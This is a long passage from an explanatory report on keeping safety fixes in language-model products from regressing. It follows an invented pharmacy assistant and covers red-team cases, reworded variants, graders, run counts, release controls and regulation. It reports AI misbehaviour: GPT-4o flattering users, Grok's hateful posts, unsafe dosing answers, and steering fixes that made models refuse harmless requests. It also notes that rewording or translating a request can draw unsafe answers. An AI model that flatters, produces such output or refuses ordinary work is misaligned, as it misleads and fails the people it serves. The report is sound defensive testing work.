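Next, the team shortens the conversation by removing one message at a time and rerunning the rest. Removing the questions about opening hours and delivery makes no difference, but removing the request for short answers lowers the failure rate to 1%. The stored case therefore keeps two messages. It takes less compute to run than the full conversation, and a change in opening hours can't affect it. Some failures only appear after many messages, though. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fixed set of 224 Korean prompts, some of them from an in-house red-team event. Of these cases, 78% are conversations with several messages,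 and the longest has 78 messages.

The team then states the rule that the answer broke, which is that the assistant must not give a dose until it knows the patient's age. Requiring the reply to contain "how old" would be a worse test, because it would reject a reply that asks for a date of birth and accept one that recommends two tablets and then asks how old the son is. Zhou's framework also compares versions by whether their replies follow such constraints, not by whether the wording is identical.

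A pharmacist should confirm the property and the expected answers, because tests that a model writes from current behaviour can preserve a fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) injected faults into past changes to software projects and had language models write tests for the faulty code. For between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, the resulting suites included a test that would fail if the code were repaired. Several changes later, 83% to 91% of those tests still passed only on the faulty code. The study concerns ordinary programs, but a model-written answer key that lists "two tablets" as the expected answer would preserve a fault in the same way.

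### Variants and matched safe cases

A test that stores only one wording of a harmful request can make a system look safer than it is. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests in their original wording and in four other versions: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe answer in at least one other version. No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model, so a team can't rely on testing just one rewording.

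More attempts give a model more chances to fail, so the researchers also repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, at the least random setting. None of these 370 requests produced a new unsafe answer. For those models at that setting, rewording a request was more informative than repeating it. The models are old, so the exact percentages matter less than the method.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template for building a set of variants. It starts with a request that a model is known to have answered harmfully, then adds ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, one version with inverted capitals and three with spelling or grammar mistakes. It also adds ten harmless requests. Five keep the structure of the harmful request but change its purpose, and five use its alarming words innocently.

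They used these sets to compare four fixes that alter a model's internal numbers as it runs. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and its scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Fix | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
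| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |

AdaSteer and AST look equally good on the harmful requests, but AST made the model refuse more than 70% of the harmless ones. CAST hardly changed the MMLU score, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell by 22 points. A team that checked only the original failure and a general ability test would have missed that damage.

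In the row without a fix, the model had failed on every original request but still refused 18.2% of the set as a whole. For another model, the figure was 40.1%. The pharmacy should run its variants on the unfixed assistant first, because a variant that passes before the fix can't show that the fix works.

For the dose failure, the team writes 20 variants, including one in Spanish, one that misspells paracetamol and one about a niece. The matched safe cases include a customer who says her son is 34, whose question the assistant should answer without asking for his age. Another customer asks only what a box of paracetamol costs. These cases fail if the assistant now asks everyone's age before answering.

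The team hides six of the 20 variants from the developers. A developer who can see every variant may write a prompt line that works for "my son" and few other wordings. If the visible variants pass and the hidden ones fail, the fix is probably too narrow.

### The grader and the configuration

A person or a program now has to judge the replies. A keyword search takes little compute and always labels the same reply the same way, but Zhou and colleagues found that theirs labelled under 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. They used a language model instead and compared its labels with a person's on 185 replies. Agreement on unsafe answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

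Even a good grader may be too inaccurate for rare failures. The classifier in *PatchBench* disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 15 of 202 replies (7.4%). That is accurate enough to separate fixes that differ by 50 points, but the error rate is far above the 1% failure rate that the pharmacy wants to detect. Suppose the pharmacy's grader wrongly fails 1% of good replies, and the assistant fails once in 1,000 runs. Those runs would produce about ten false reports and at most one true report. A person therefore has to read every reported failure, along with a sample of the passes.

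The scoring rules must also cover outcomes that are neither right nor wrong. A.X K2's developers count a request that returns no response as a successful attack. Under that rule, a slower server could make a model look less safe.

Finally, the team records the whole configuration: the model version, system prompt, scaffold code, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, filters, settings, and the grader and its instructions. Without this record, the team cannot rule out a change in any of them as the cause of a later failure. But the provider may not reveal everything. For *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tested Claude through its website, which displayed no permanent version numbers, so they could record only the visible model names and test times.

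### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and a 95% chance of detection:

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The team needs 299 runs. If the dose failure returned at its original rate of 12%, 24 runs would be enough. The pharmacy could therefore do 24 runs after every edit and 299 before each release, although the shorter check would often miss the failure if it returned at a lower rate.

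If n runs produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. With 300 runs, that limit is about 1%, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. The limit applies to the mix of wordings in the test suite, which may not match what customers write.

Dividing 300 runs among the 20 variants gives 15 each. If one variant fails 10% of the time and the others never do, those 15 runs have a 79% chance of catching it. Using more variants with fewer runs each would cover more wordings but make it easier to miss an occasional failure in any one of them.

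Requiring zero failures blocks some good releases. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. If the team allows one failure, it needs 473 runs for the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and the chance of blocking that assistant falls to 8%. If the team tests 50 stored findings this way, almost every release would still trigger at least one false alarm. The team should decide in advance how it will recheck a failure, or people may rerun the test until it passes.

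The threshold also depends on how serious the failure is. *AgentAssay* (2026) declares a regression only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum, which avoids flagging trivial changes. A minimum of two percentage points might suit a rule about tone, but for the dose rule it could allow nearly one dangerous answer in 50 without declaring a regression.

### Comparing two versions

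Suppose the pharmacy's full suite has 1,000 cases, and the assistant passes 980 both before and after a change of model.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 965 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 15 | 5 |

The total is the same, but there are 15 negative flips. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare pass-or-fail results on the same cases, ignores the 970 whose result did not change. It asks whether the other 30 split more unevenly than coin tosses would. With b newly failed cases and c repaired ones, the usual statistic is:

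(b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 15)² / 30 = 0

The test correctly shows no net change because the pass rate is identical, but it does not rule out new failures. By contrast, when Zhou and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese, GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe answers to 24 requests it had previously handled safely, and safe answers to only two it had previously handled unsafely. A set of 26 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about once in 95,000 attempts.

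McNemar's test is weak when few cases change, so *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) leaves out comparisons with fewer than 20 changed cases. If an update breaks five cases and repairs none, the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The pharmacy still has to read those five answers, because they could all be dangerous.

The test also assumes that the cases are independent, as *SudoBench* (2026) notes about its own use of the test. Twenty wordings of the dose question are not independent, because one deleted prompt line could break them all. Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. *SudoBench* reports 270 tests without correcting for their number, so up to about 13 could look significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

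McNemar's test also treats each result as fixed, although a model may pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. If each of the 1,000 cases had a 2% chance of failing under each version, about 20 would newly fail and about 20 would recover without any real change. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) repeated some of its experiments because of this variation. The pharmacy should rerun its 15 newly failed cases perhaps 20 times on each version. A case that the old version passes every time and the new one fails 12 times out of 20 has almost certainly broken.

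Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic that counts changes in both directions:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the probability that two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome for the same request. In the 1,000-case example, if the only outcome types are pass and fail, D is 30/1,000, or 3%, while McNemar's statistic is zero.

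Recording more types of outcome makes D more useful. Suppose the old assistant asked for the patient's age in all 300 runs, and the new one instead sends the customer to a pharmacist in 60 of them. Neither version breaks the dose rule, but D is 20%, and the team can decide whether the new assistant is sending customers away unnecessarily. D does not detect differences within one type of outcome. If both versions answer but the new one doubles the dose, D is zero, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness separately. They offer D as part of a conceptual framework and do not test it. A team that uses it should also compare the old version with itself, since random variation alone will produce some disagreement.

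Grouping related cases can help separate real losses from noise. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) argue that one failed case gives too little information and that an overall score hides too much detail, so they divide a suite into slices, groups of similar cases that tend to pass or fail together. Their software also predicts which slices a change is most likely to have harmed. On software repair tasks, it found the harmed slices sooner than testing in random order did. In a red-team suite, the variants of one finding form a natural slice. If the 15 new failures are scattered over 15 findings, they may be noise, but if 12 of them concern the dose rule, that fix probably no longer works.

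### How suites decay

A suite that works well this year may be much less useful next year, even if nobody touches it.

One reason is saturation, which occurs when models score so high that a test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Its measure may exaggerate the problem because it treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. Such a test counts as highly saturated when its top scores range from 86% to 90%, although an ordinary calculation would distinguish those scores. Larger test sets were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

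A regression test should end in a perfect score, but that score doesn't show whether the system passes easily or only just. A team can find out by adding harder variants, as OpenAI did with its Production Benchmarks, but the new scores can't then be compared with earlier ones. Running the old and new cases together for one release preserves the comparison, though the team has to pay for both.

Fixes can also become fitted to the stored wording of a test. Hidden variants guard against this, but whenever the team shows one to the developers to investigate a failure, it has to write a replacement and check it on a version without the fix. Keeping such a version available may be impossible once the provider retires the model.

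A grader's verdicts can also change drastically when its model is updated. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same scientific papers by earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points for Claude and 53 for Gemini, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. A safety team that updated its grader could see a similar shift in its test results and mistakenly attribute it to the product.

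Newer graders aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open models as reviewers of research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Mistral still wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score. Zhang and Yang distinguish three problems, each of which needs a different response:

- If all scores shift but their order stays the same, the team can recalibrate the scale.
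- If the order changes, the team has to grade the old answers again.
- If the grader stops telling good answers from bad ones, the team shouldn't use it.

They suggest an audit of about 200 grading calls to find out which problem a new version has.

A fixed set of answers with human labels can show whether the product or the grader has changed. Because the product can't affect those answers, any change in their scores comes from the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a continuous monitor built on this idea. The monitor detected a change of grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When Li instead made the grader's instructions stricter, the monitor identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common, simpler method, repeating a standard significance test after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of trials in which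 nothing had changed. Li's monitor cost about 64% as much as having the expensive grader score every answer. For the pharmacy, pharmacists would also have to label the fixed set.

Finally, stored cases stop resembling real use. Customers who once typed questions may start sending photographs of medicine boxes, and a suite of typed questions will not test how the assistant reads those photographs. The team can add cases from live conversations, but it has to remove personal information and label the replies. If it wants to compare the assistant with older versions, it also has to rerun those versions on the new cases.

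Deleting old test cases is riskier than adding new ones. The OpenSSH flaw came back 14 years after its repair, when a test for it might have looked obsolete. The pharmacy can safely retire the dose test if the assistant stops giving doses at all. It should also correct a test if medical guidance changes, because an outdated test will reject correct answers.

### Frozen, refreshed and coverage-guided suites

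A frozen suite is best for checking whether a known failure has returned, because it tests the old and new versions of a system on the same cases. It leaves everything outside those cases untested. In Zhou's framework, the suite runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or a large part of the document collection changes. Zhou based the framework on published research and experience with a clinical research product, and notes that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations.

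Refreshing the suite with live failures adds problems the original testers did not imagine. But if the pharmacy replaces 200 of its 1,000 cases and the score falls from 98% to 95%, the new cases may simply be harder. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. The persistent set shows what the update broke, and the fresh set shows how well the system handles current requests. This is probably the best arrangement for most companies that can maintain both.

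Neither method reveals whether the suite covers enough kinds of danger. Coverage criteria try to measure this. Software testers have long counted how many lines of a program their tests execute, but a language model uses much the same code for every request. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, look at the model's internal activations instead:

1. They run a small set of harmful prompts through the model and record its activations at one layer.
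2. They find the main directions in which those activations vary and treat each direction as a safety concept.
3. For every prompt in the suite, they calculate how strongly it activates each concept.
4. They combine these values into six coverage scores, some for single concepts and some for combinations.

The activation of concept j by prompt x is:

f_j(x) = v_jᵀ(h(x) − μ₀)

Here h(x) is the list of internal numbers for the prompt, μ₀ is the average list for the harmful prompts from the first step, and v_j is the direction of the concept. If each list had only two numbers, a difference of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.8, 0.6) would give 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.

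Wei and colleagues report that their scores rise when a suite contains effective attacks and stay steady when it contains duplicates or harmless prompts. This makes sense for judging a collection of attacks but suits a regression suite less well. The scores are designed not to rise for rewordings, even though Zhou, Yao and colleagues found that rewordings expose failures that the original wording misses. They also don't rise for the matched safe cases that catch false refusals. A team that trimmed its suite to maximise coverage could delete both the rewordings and the safe cases.

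The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so the pharmacy couldn't use it on a closed model. The pharmacy could instead list its risks by hand and count the cases for each, as Chishti and colleagues did with three categories of coding task. They acknowledge that their suite has no principled guarantee of coverage, and they treat designing one as an open research problem.

### Have stored tests caught a returning failure?

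There seems to be no published case of a test built from a red-team finding catching the same failure when it returned after a routine change. The closest company example is from OpenAI, which found through its Production Benchmarks that GPT-5.1 Instant had partly lost the mental-health fix. But the cases in those benchmarks came from difficult conversations, not from a single red-team finding.

In a small study of Claude models, Chishti and colleagues found that database code that Sonnet 4 wrote passed all its tests one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected that the provider had made a hidden change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and other results varied between identical runs. A fault that appears in 20% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in five runs, so random variation could explain the difference. Nobody had fixed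 the fault beforehand, so the study also doesn't show a fixed failure returning.

Other studies show that repeated tests can detect losses, but they don't show a fixed failure returning. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared models that write Python code and found that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open Qwen model's score on adversarial safety tests fell slightly, from 95.9% to 93.4%, after further training for legal and tax work.

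Companies have little reason to announce that a stored test stopped a bad release, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that the tests don't work. But without such cases, the argument for the tests rests mainly on logic and on experience with ordinary software.

### Do stored tests give false assurance?

Critics of fixed suites argue that a long list of passed tests makes a system look safer than it is. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that uses the result of each test to choose the next. The system found more failures than replaying the fixed cases did for every model with a baseline. Wei and colleagues add that resisting one static dataset doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. Bakman and colleagues proved that no test of a model's answers can guarantee its safety after further training.

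Defenders of regression tests reply that the tests are meant to guard against known failures, not to find new ones. They argue that the comparison in *CART* therefore measures the wrong thing. A search that adapts to each version gives different versions different inputs, so it can find new weaknesses but can't easily show whether an old one has stayed fixed. In Zhou's framework, exploration and consolidation are separate activities, and the company has to do both.

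The reply is convincing about what the tests are for, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A stored test can give false assurance even about the failure it was written for, if the fix works only on the stored wording or the grader has become more lenient. Hidden variants and human-labelled answers reduce that risk. The rest of the dispute is about how companies use the results. Reporting that "all 1,000 tests passed" encourages people to conclude that the assistant is safe. It would be more accurate to report that the dose failure did not occur in 300 runs across 20 wordings, and to state separately how much time testers had spent looking for new failures. The critics are right if a company cuts that search to maintain its growing test suite.

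## How companies control changes to live systems

A stored test protects a fix only if someone runs it before a change goes live and can stop the change when the test fails. Software companies have long used release controls to do this, and the same controls can cover changes to prompts, scaffolds and models.

### Eight controls and the four routes of loss

Suppose the pharmacy's engineer wants to halve the length of the system prompt. If the pharmacy had every control in the table, the edit would go through them in this order. No study seems to have measured how often each control preserves a fix, so the ratings are judgements based on how the controls work.

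| Control | Line deleted | Line outweighed | Old text restored | Supporting part replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Named owner | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Review | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Tests on each model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Line-by-line ablation | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Trial on a small share of traffic | If common | If common | If common | If common |
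| Monitoring | After harm | After harm | After harm | After harm |
| Rollback | Reverses it | Reverses it | Can cause it | Reverses it |

A version history stores every earlier copy of the prompt and a note on each change, but this protects the dosing line only if the note explains why the line is there. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how, without such notes, new developers can remove phrases that look odd, "unknowingly re-introducing defects the prompt was crafted to avoid". The taxonomy draws on research papers and providers' guidelines, and gives no estimate of how often this happens. It also describes a developer who fixes one copy of a prompt but misses another elsewhere in the code.

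A fix's named owner must agree before anyone removes or weakens it. For example, an engineer editing a medical assistant's prompt may be thinking only about speed, while a pharmacist would see at once why the assistant has to ask about the last dose. The engineer has to know that an edit affects the fix to consult its owner, so an owner is little help when a new instruction to be brief outweighs the instruction to ask.

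Reviewers can miss contradictions in a prompt because they usually look only at the lines that changed. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt in which a developer reduced the size of each piece of code from 400 lines to 150 but left a later request for "the next 400 lines". Another prompt contained an instruction to write chapters that were "not short", followed by "Keep it short!" A reviewer who saw only the new line could have approved either edit. Reviewing prompt files also can't catch old instructions that return through other code, as Grok's did in July 2025.

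Tests on each model can catch all four kinds of loss if the team has a stored case for the failure. The tests have to cover every model in the product, because an instruction written for one may also affect the others. For example, Anthropic's length limit was meant for Opus 4.7 but also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

Chishti and colleagues propose a way to turn test results into a release decision. The company writes down what the system must do, groups its tests by type of risk and sets a threshold for each group. If any group falls below its threshold, the company holds the update for review. In their example, a coding assistant must pass over 95% of its database tests, produce valid JSON (a structured data format) every time and commit no security violations.

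Researchers tried the grouped tests on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Database and login code stayed mostly stable, but the JSON tasks often broke. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. An average over all the prompts could have hidden these failures. But the trial was small, they chose their thresholds by intuition, and no company used the method to approve or block a real release.

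Ablation shows what each line of the prompt contributes, but it can mislead a team that has the wrong tests. If the pharmacy measures only speed and politeness, removing the dosing line won't change the results, and the line will look useless. Two lines can also prevent the same failure, so that it appears only when the team removes both. Ablation also requires many runs. Testing a 200-line prompt with 299 runs per line, enough to detect a 1% failure rate, would take about 60,000 runs for a single stored finding.

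A trial on a small share of live traffic exposes fewer people to a bad version, but may take a long time to reveal a rare failure. Suppose the pharmacy has 20,000 conversations a day, and in 40 of them a parent asks about another dose without saying when the child had the last one. A trial on 5% of traffic would include two of these conversations a day. If the dosing failure returned at a rate of 12%, the trial would have to run for 12 days to have a 95% chance of the failure occurring at least once. At a rate of 1%, it would have to run for about five months, and in either case somebody would have to recognise the bad answer.

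Monitoring continues after the full release, when it covers all the traffic but has the same weakness. Rolling back to an earlier version can then end the harm quickly, but that version lacks any fix made since. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by running its stored tests on the old version before restoring it, or by keeping safety lines in a separate file that a rollback does not change.

### How ordinary teams manage prompts

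Most evidence on everyday practice comes from open-source projects, whose histories anyone can read. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub projects, up to August 2024. Developers on GitHub save their work in "commits", each with a short message. Of the 931 commits that changed a prompt, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the change in their messages, and 142 of those used only general phrases such as "Update prompts". Fewer than 7% of the messages therefore gave any specific detail about the prompt change.

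Developers in these projects added instructions and constraints almost four times as often as they removed them, so they were probably more likely to add instructions that competed with an old safety rule than to remove the rule. Direct contradictions seem rare, though. A language model flagged 205 changes as possibly inconsistent, and the researchers confirmed 15. The model may have missed others, and two rules can compete without contradicting each other.

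Few of these teams could have tested whether a prompt change had undone a fix. When Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to compare answers before and after documented prompt changes in 101 projects, only seven projects had suitable test cases or example inputs. One reason may be that GitHub has automatic quality checks for code but not for prompts, according to *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025), a study of 24,800 prompts in 92 repositories. Both studies cover open-source work, and companies may have better tests that they don't publish.

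Interviews suggest that many companies do not control changes to their live systems. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use. Fifteen had no set of tasks with expected answers and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring, so they would learn that a fixed failure had returned mainly from their users.

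Many of the agents have a person checking their work. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 respondents to a question about evaluation used human checks. Human checks can be a strong safeguard when an engineer approves each action, but the parent who asks about paracetamol has no expert to check the answer. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own professional networks in 2025, so the percentages may not describe companies in general.

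Tests of scaffolds have gaps as well. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the code that depends on a model's output in ten popular open-source agents. In the pharmacy's scaffold, this would include the code that receives the model's request for the minimum dosing interval and runs the lookup. The projects' own tests ran an average of only 44% of the lines in such code, ranging from 5% to 93%.

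A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it. When the researchers inserted small artificial faults, the tests detected 34% of them on average. Tests generally covered code that guards tool use better than code that coordinates several agents. Tests generated by Xiong and colleagues' new tool for agent code found 88 previously unknown bugs in the ten agents. They detected only 43 of a set of 250 past bugs, but the best existing tool detected two.

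Conventional regression tests dominate in agent projects, and far fewer projects test systematically whether an agent oversteps its permissions or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026). One project, oh-my-claudecode, checks that every subagent's prompt starts with a fixed block of instructions and that the parts after it stay in order. The pharmacy could use the same simple check to make sure its dosing line reaches every model call, though this wouldn't show whether the model follows it.

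### What three companies promised

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised better controls after their incidents. Outsiders can check some of these promises, but most concern internal work that the companies don't publish.

xAI made three promises in May 2025, after Grok's "white genocide" replies. According to the statement printed by VentureBeat, it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. It did not specify the new checks, as *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* points out.

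Less than two months later, deprecated instructions returned and Grok praised Hitler. One of the lines xAI blamed told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison (2025) found that this line had never appeared in xAI's published prompts, so the public could not have reviewed it. Staff were updating the public files by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

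xAI did publish its next repairs, including the instruction not to rely on the views of "past Grok". In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a nonprofit's rating of AI companies, credited xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products. It found no such transparency at Google DeepMind or Meta. On balance, xAI seems to have partly kept this promise, although outsiders can't confirm that the published text always matches the live text.

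xAI's record on its other two promises is weaker. Its rule about editing prompts may not have covered the July update, and xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed that update. If the monitoring team existed by then, the bot still posted for 16 hours.

In May 2025, after releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, OpenAI committed to treating issues such as deception, poor reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

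OpenAI kept the promise about tests, at least for its next major model. The system card for GPT-5, published that August, included sycophancy scores. There is no clear public example of OpenAI blocking a launch over behaviour of this kind. It released GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol although some of their safety scores had fallen. Neither release necessarily broke OpenAI's promises, because it never said that every decline would block a launch. But OpenAI has not published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell which declines would.

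OpenAI replaced a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's biology tests, so a test result can change what the company ships. But OpenAI already tested for biological misuse before launches, so the case provides little evidence about the promise on behaviour.

Anthropic has made the promises most relevant to prompt edits. In April 2026 it said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and would continue removing individual lines to see what effect each one has. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable. It had already built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and had told developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for.

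Anthropic's later release notes don't show whether it kept these promises. It published no test results that May when it removed the malware reminder or introduced the "lean system prompt", though it may have run every test it promised. The extra precautions apply only to changes that "could trade off against intelligence", so an edit that improves coding but weakens a refusal might not qualify. Anthropic also didn't say how many of the tests for every prompt change would concern safety.

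### What a pinned version protects

A company that builds on someone else's model can't control the provider's releases, but it can often choose a pinned version, a dated copy that the provider promises not to change. With a pinned version, the pharmacy's prompt line can't suddenly stop working because of a new model, and its engineers have time to test the replacement before they switch.

The promise usually covers only the model, and much of the system around it can still change. A provider may update its filters or the software that runs the model while the customer keeps using the same name. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 although its interface had not changed. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place, and another inserted stray characters into answers. The pharmacy's own edits and any change in its retriever could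 also cause failures. It therefore has to rerun its tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes.

Customers who pin a model version also miss later safety fixes, and they have to move to another model when the provider eventually retires that version. Every prompt line that depended on the old model is then at risk at once. While the provider still offers the old model, teams can run it alongside a new one. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues did this because their prompts, scaffolds and tests had become fitted to the old model's behaviour, and an upgrade could break them.

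A fix that the customer trained into its own copy of the model is harder to move to a new model. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they preferred prompts partly because fine-tuned models need costly retraining when the underlying version changes. If the pharmacy had fixed the dosing failure by fine-tuning, it would have to repeat the training on the new model and test the result again.

The best time to compare the two models is before the old one's retirement date, because afterwards the pharmacy can't rerun it to find out whether a failure is new. The pharmacy should at least save the old model's answers to every stored case before then. Teams that download an open model avoid forced retirement, but they become responsible for finding and fixing its failures. Only three of the 20 teams in the interviews used open models.

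### When an edit needs new approval

Few rules on AI mention prompts directly. Under the two sets of rules that come closest, in the European Union and the United States, a change's effect on the system matters more than which file the change is in.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, to assess whether those systems meet its requirements. Providers must repeat this "conformity assessment" after a "substantial modification", according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, applies this to changes that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and to changes in the system's intended purpose.

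These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A prompt edit could count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a personnel department changes a recruitment tool's scoring weights and lowers its shortlist cut-off. The tool's risks may change even though its code and training data do not. Schnurr considers the case borderline. The classification depends largely on whether the provider anticipated the change in its first assessment, and the same is true when a vendor replaces the underlying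 model.

If the pharmacy's assistant were a high-risk system, correcting a spelling mistake would almost certainly not require a new assessment. Deleting the dosing line probably would, if the first assessment had relied on that line and had not allowed for its removal. The Act's exception for systems that keep learning after release covers automatic changes that the provider planned and assessed beforehand, so it would not apply to an engineer's unplanned edit.

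This approach is weak when a fix fails silently. The company can tell that an edit needs a new assessment only if it knows the edit may affect compliance. The engineer who shortens the prompt believes the edit won't affect compliance, and without a test nobody will correct him.

A planned change to one system can also weaken another. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to warn staff when patients deteriorate on the ward. The second system sets its alarm thresholds from the first one's scores. When the first vendor releases an update that its approved plan allows, the scores shift, and the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody changed the second system. This may happen without either vendor having made a substantial modification.

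General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these rules. They usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with, as Schnurr notes, so an ordinary edit to the prompt of Grok or Claude Code would not trigger a new assessment. But a company that uses such a model to filter job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

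The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. With its application, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes generally need a new application if they could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

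A prompt edit to an AI medical device could therefore require FDA approval, while the same edit to an ordinary customer-service bot would not. A plan might allow the manufacturer to shorten the prompt if the new version passes a stated set of dosing tests. Such a plan would make regression tests a condition of changing the product, which neither set of rules does for most chatbots. Permission to make any edit would probably be too broad, because the FDA expects specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

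### The cost of slow review

Any control that delays a harmful edit can also delay a safety fix. In the pharmacy example, parents ask the risky question 40 times a day and the assistant fails 12% of the time, so it gives about five dangerous answers a day. If the pharmacy holds the fix for a two-week trial, the assistant gives about 67 more dangerous answers in that time.

When a version of GPT-4o proved too flattering, OpenAI edited the system prompt overnight to reduce the flattery before rolling the model back. If its rules had required a long trial for every prompt edit, users would have had no protection until the rollback.

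Safety fixes need review too, because an added warning or restriction can outweigh an existing instruction or cause false refusals. Anthropic's length limit was also an addition, and only a broader set of tests revealed its harm. Running more kinds of test at once may therefore protect users better than waiting longer with the same tests.

A separate route for emergencies seems the best compromise. The pharmacy could release the dosing fix after a short check, such as 24 runs of the failing case and a few harmless questions, then complete the full tests while the fix is live. It would need to decide in advance who can use this route, since staff under pressure may start calling ordinary changes urgent.

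Each emergency edit to a system prompt also needs a deadline for a proper review. By then, the owner should either replace the added line with a tested fix or record why it has to stay. Otherwise, an engineer who doesn't know why the line is there may later delete it to save space.
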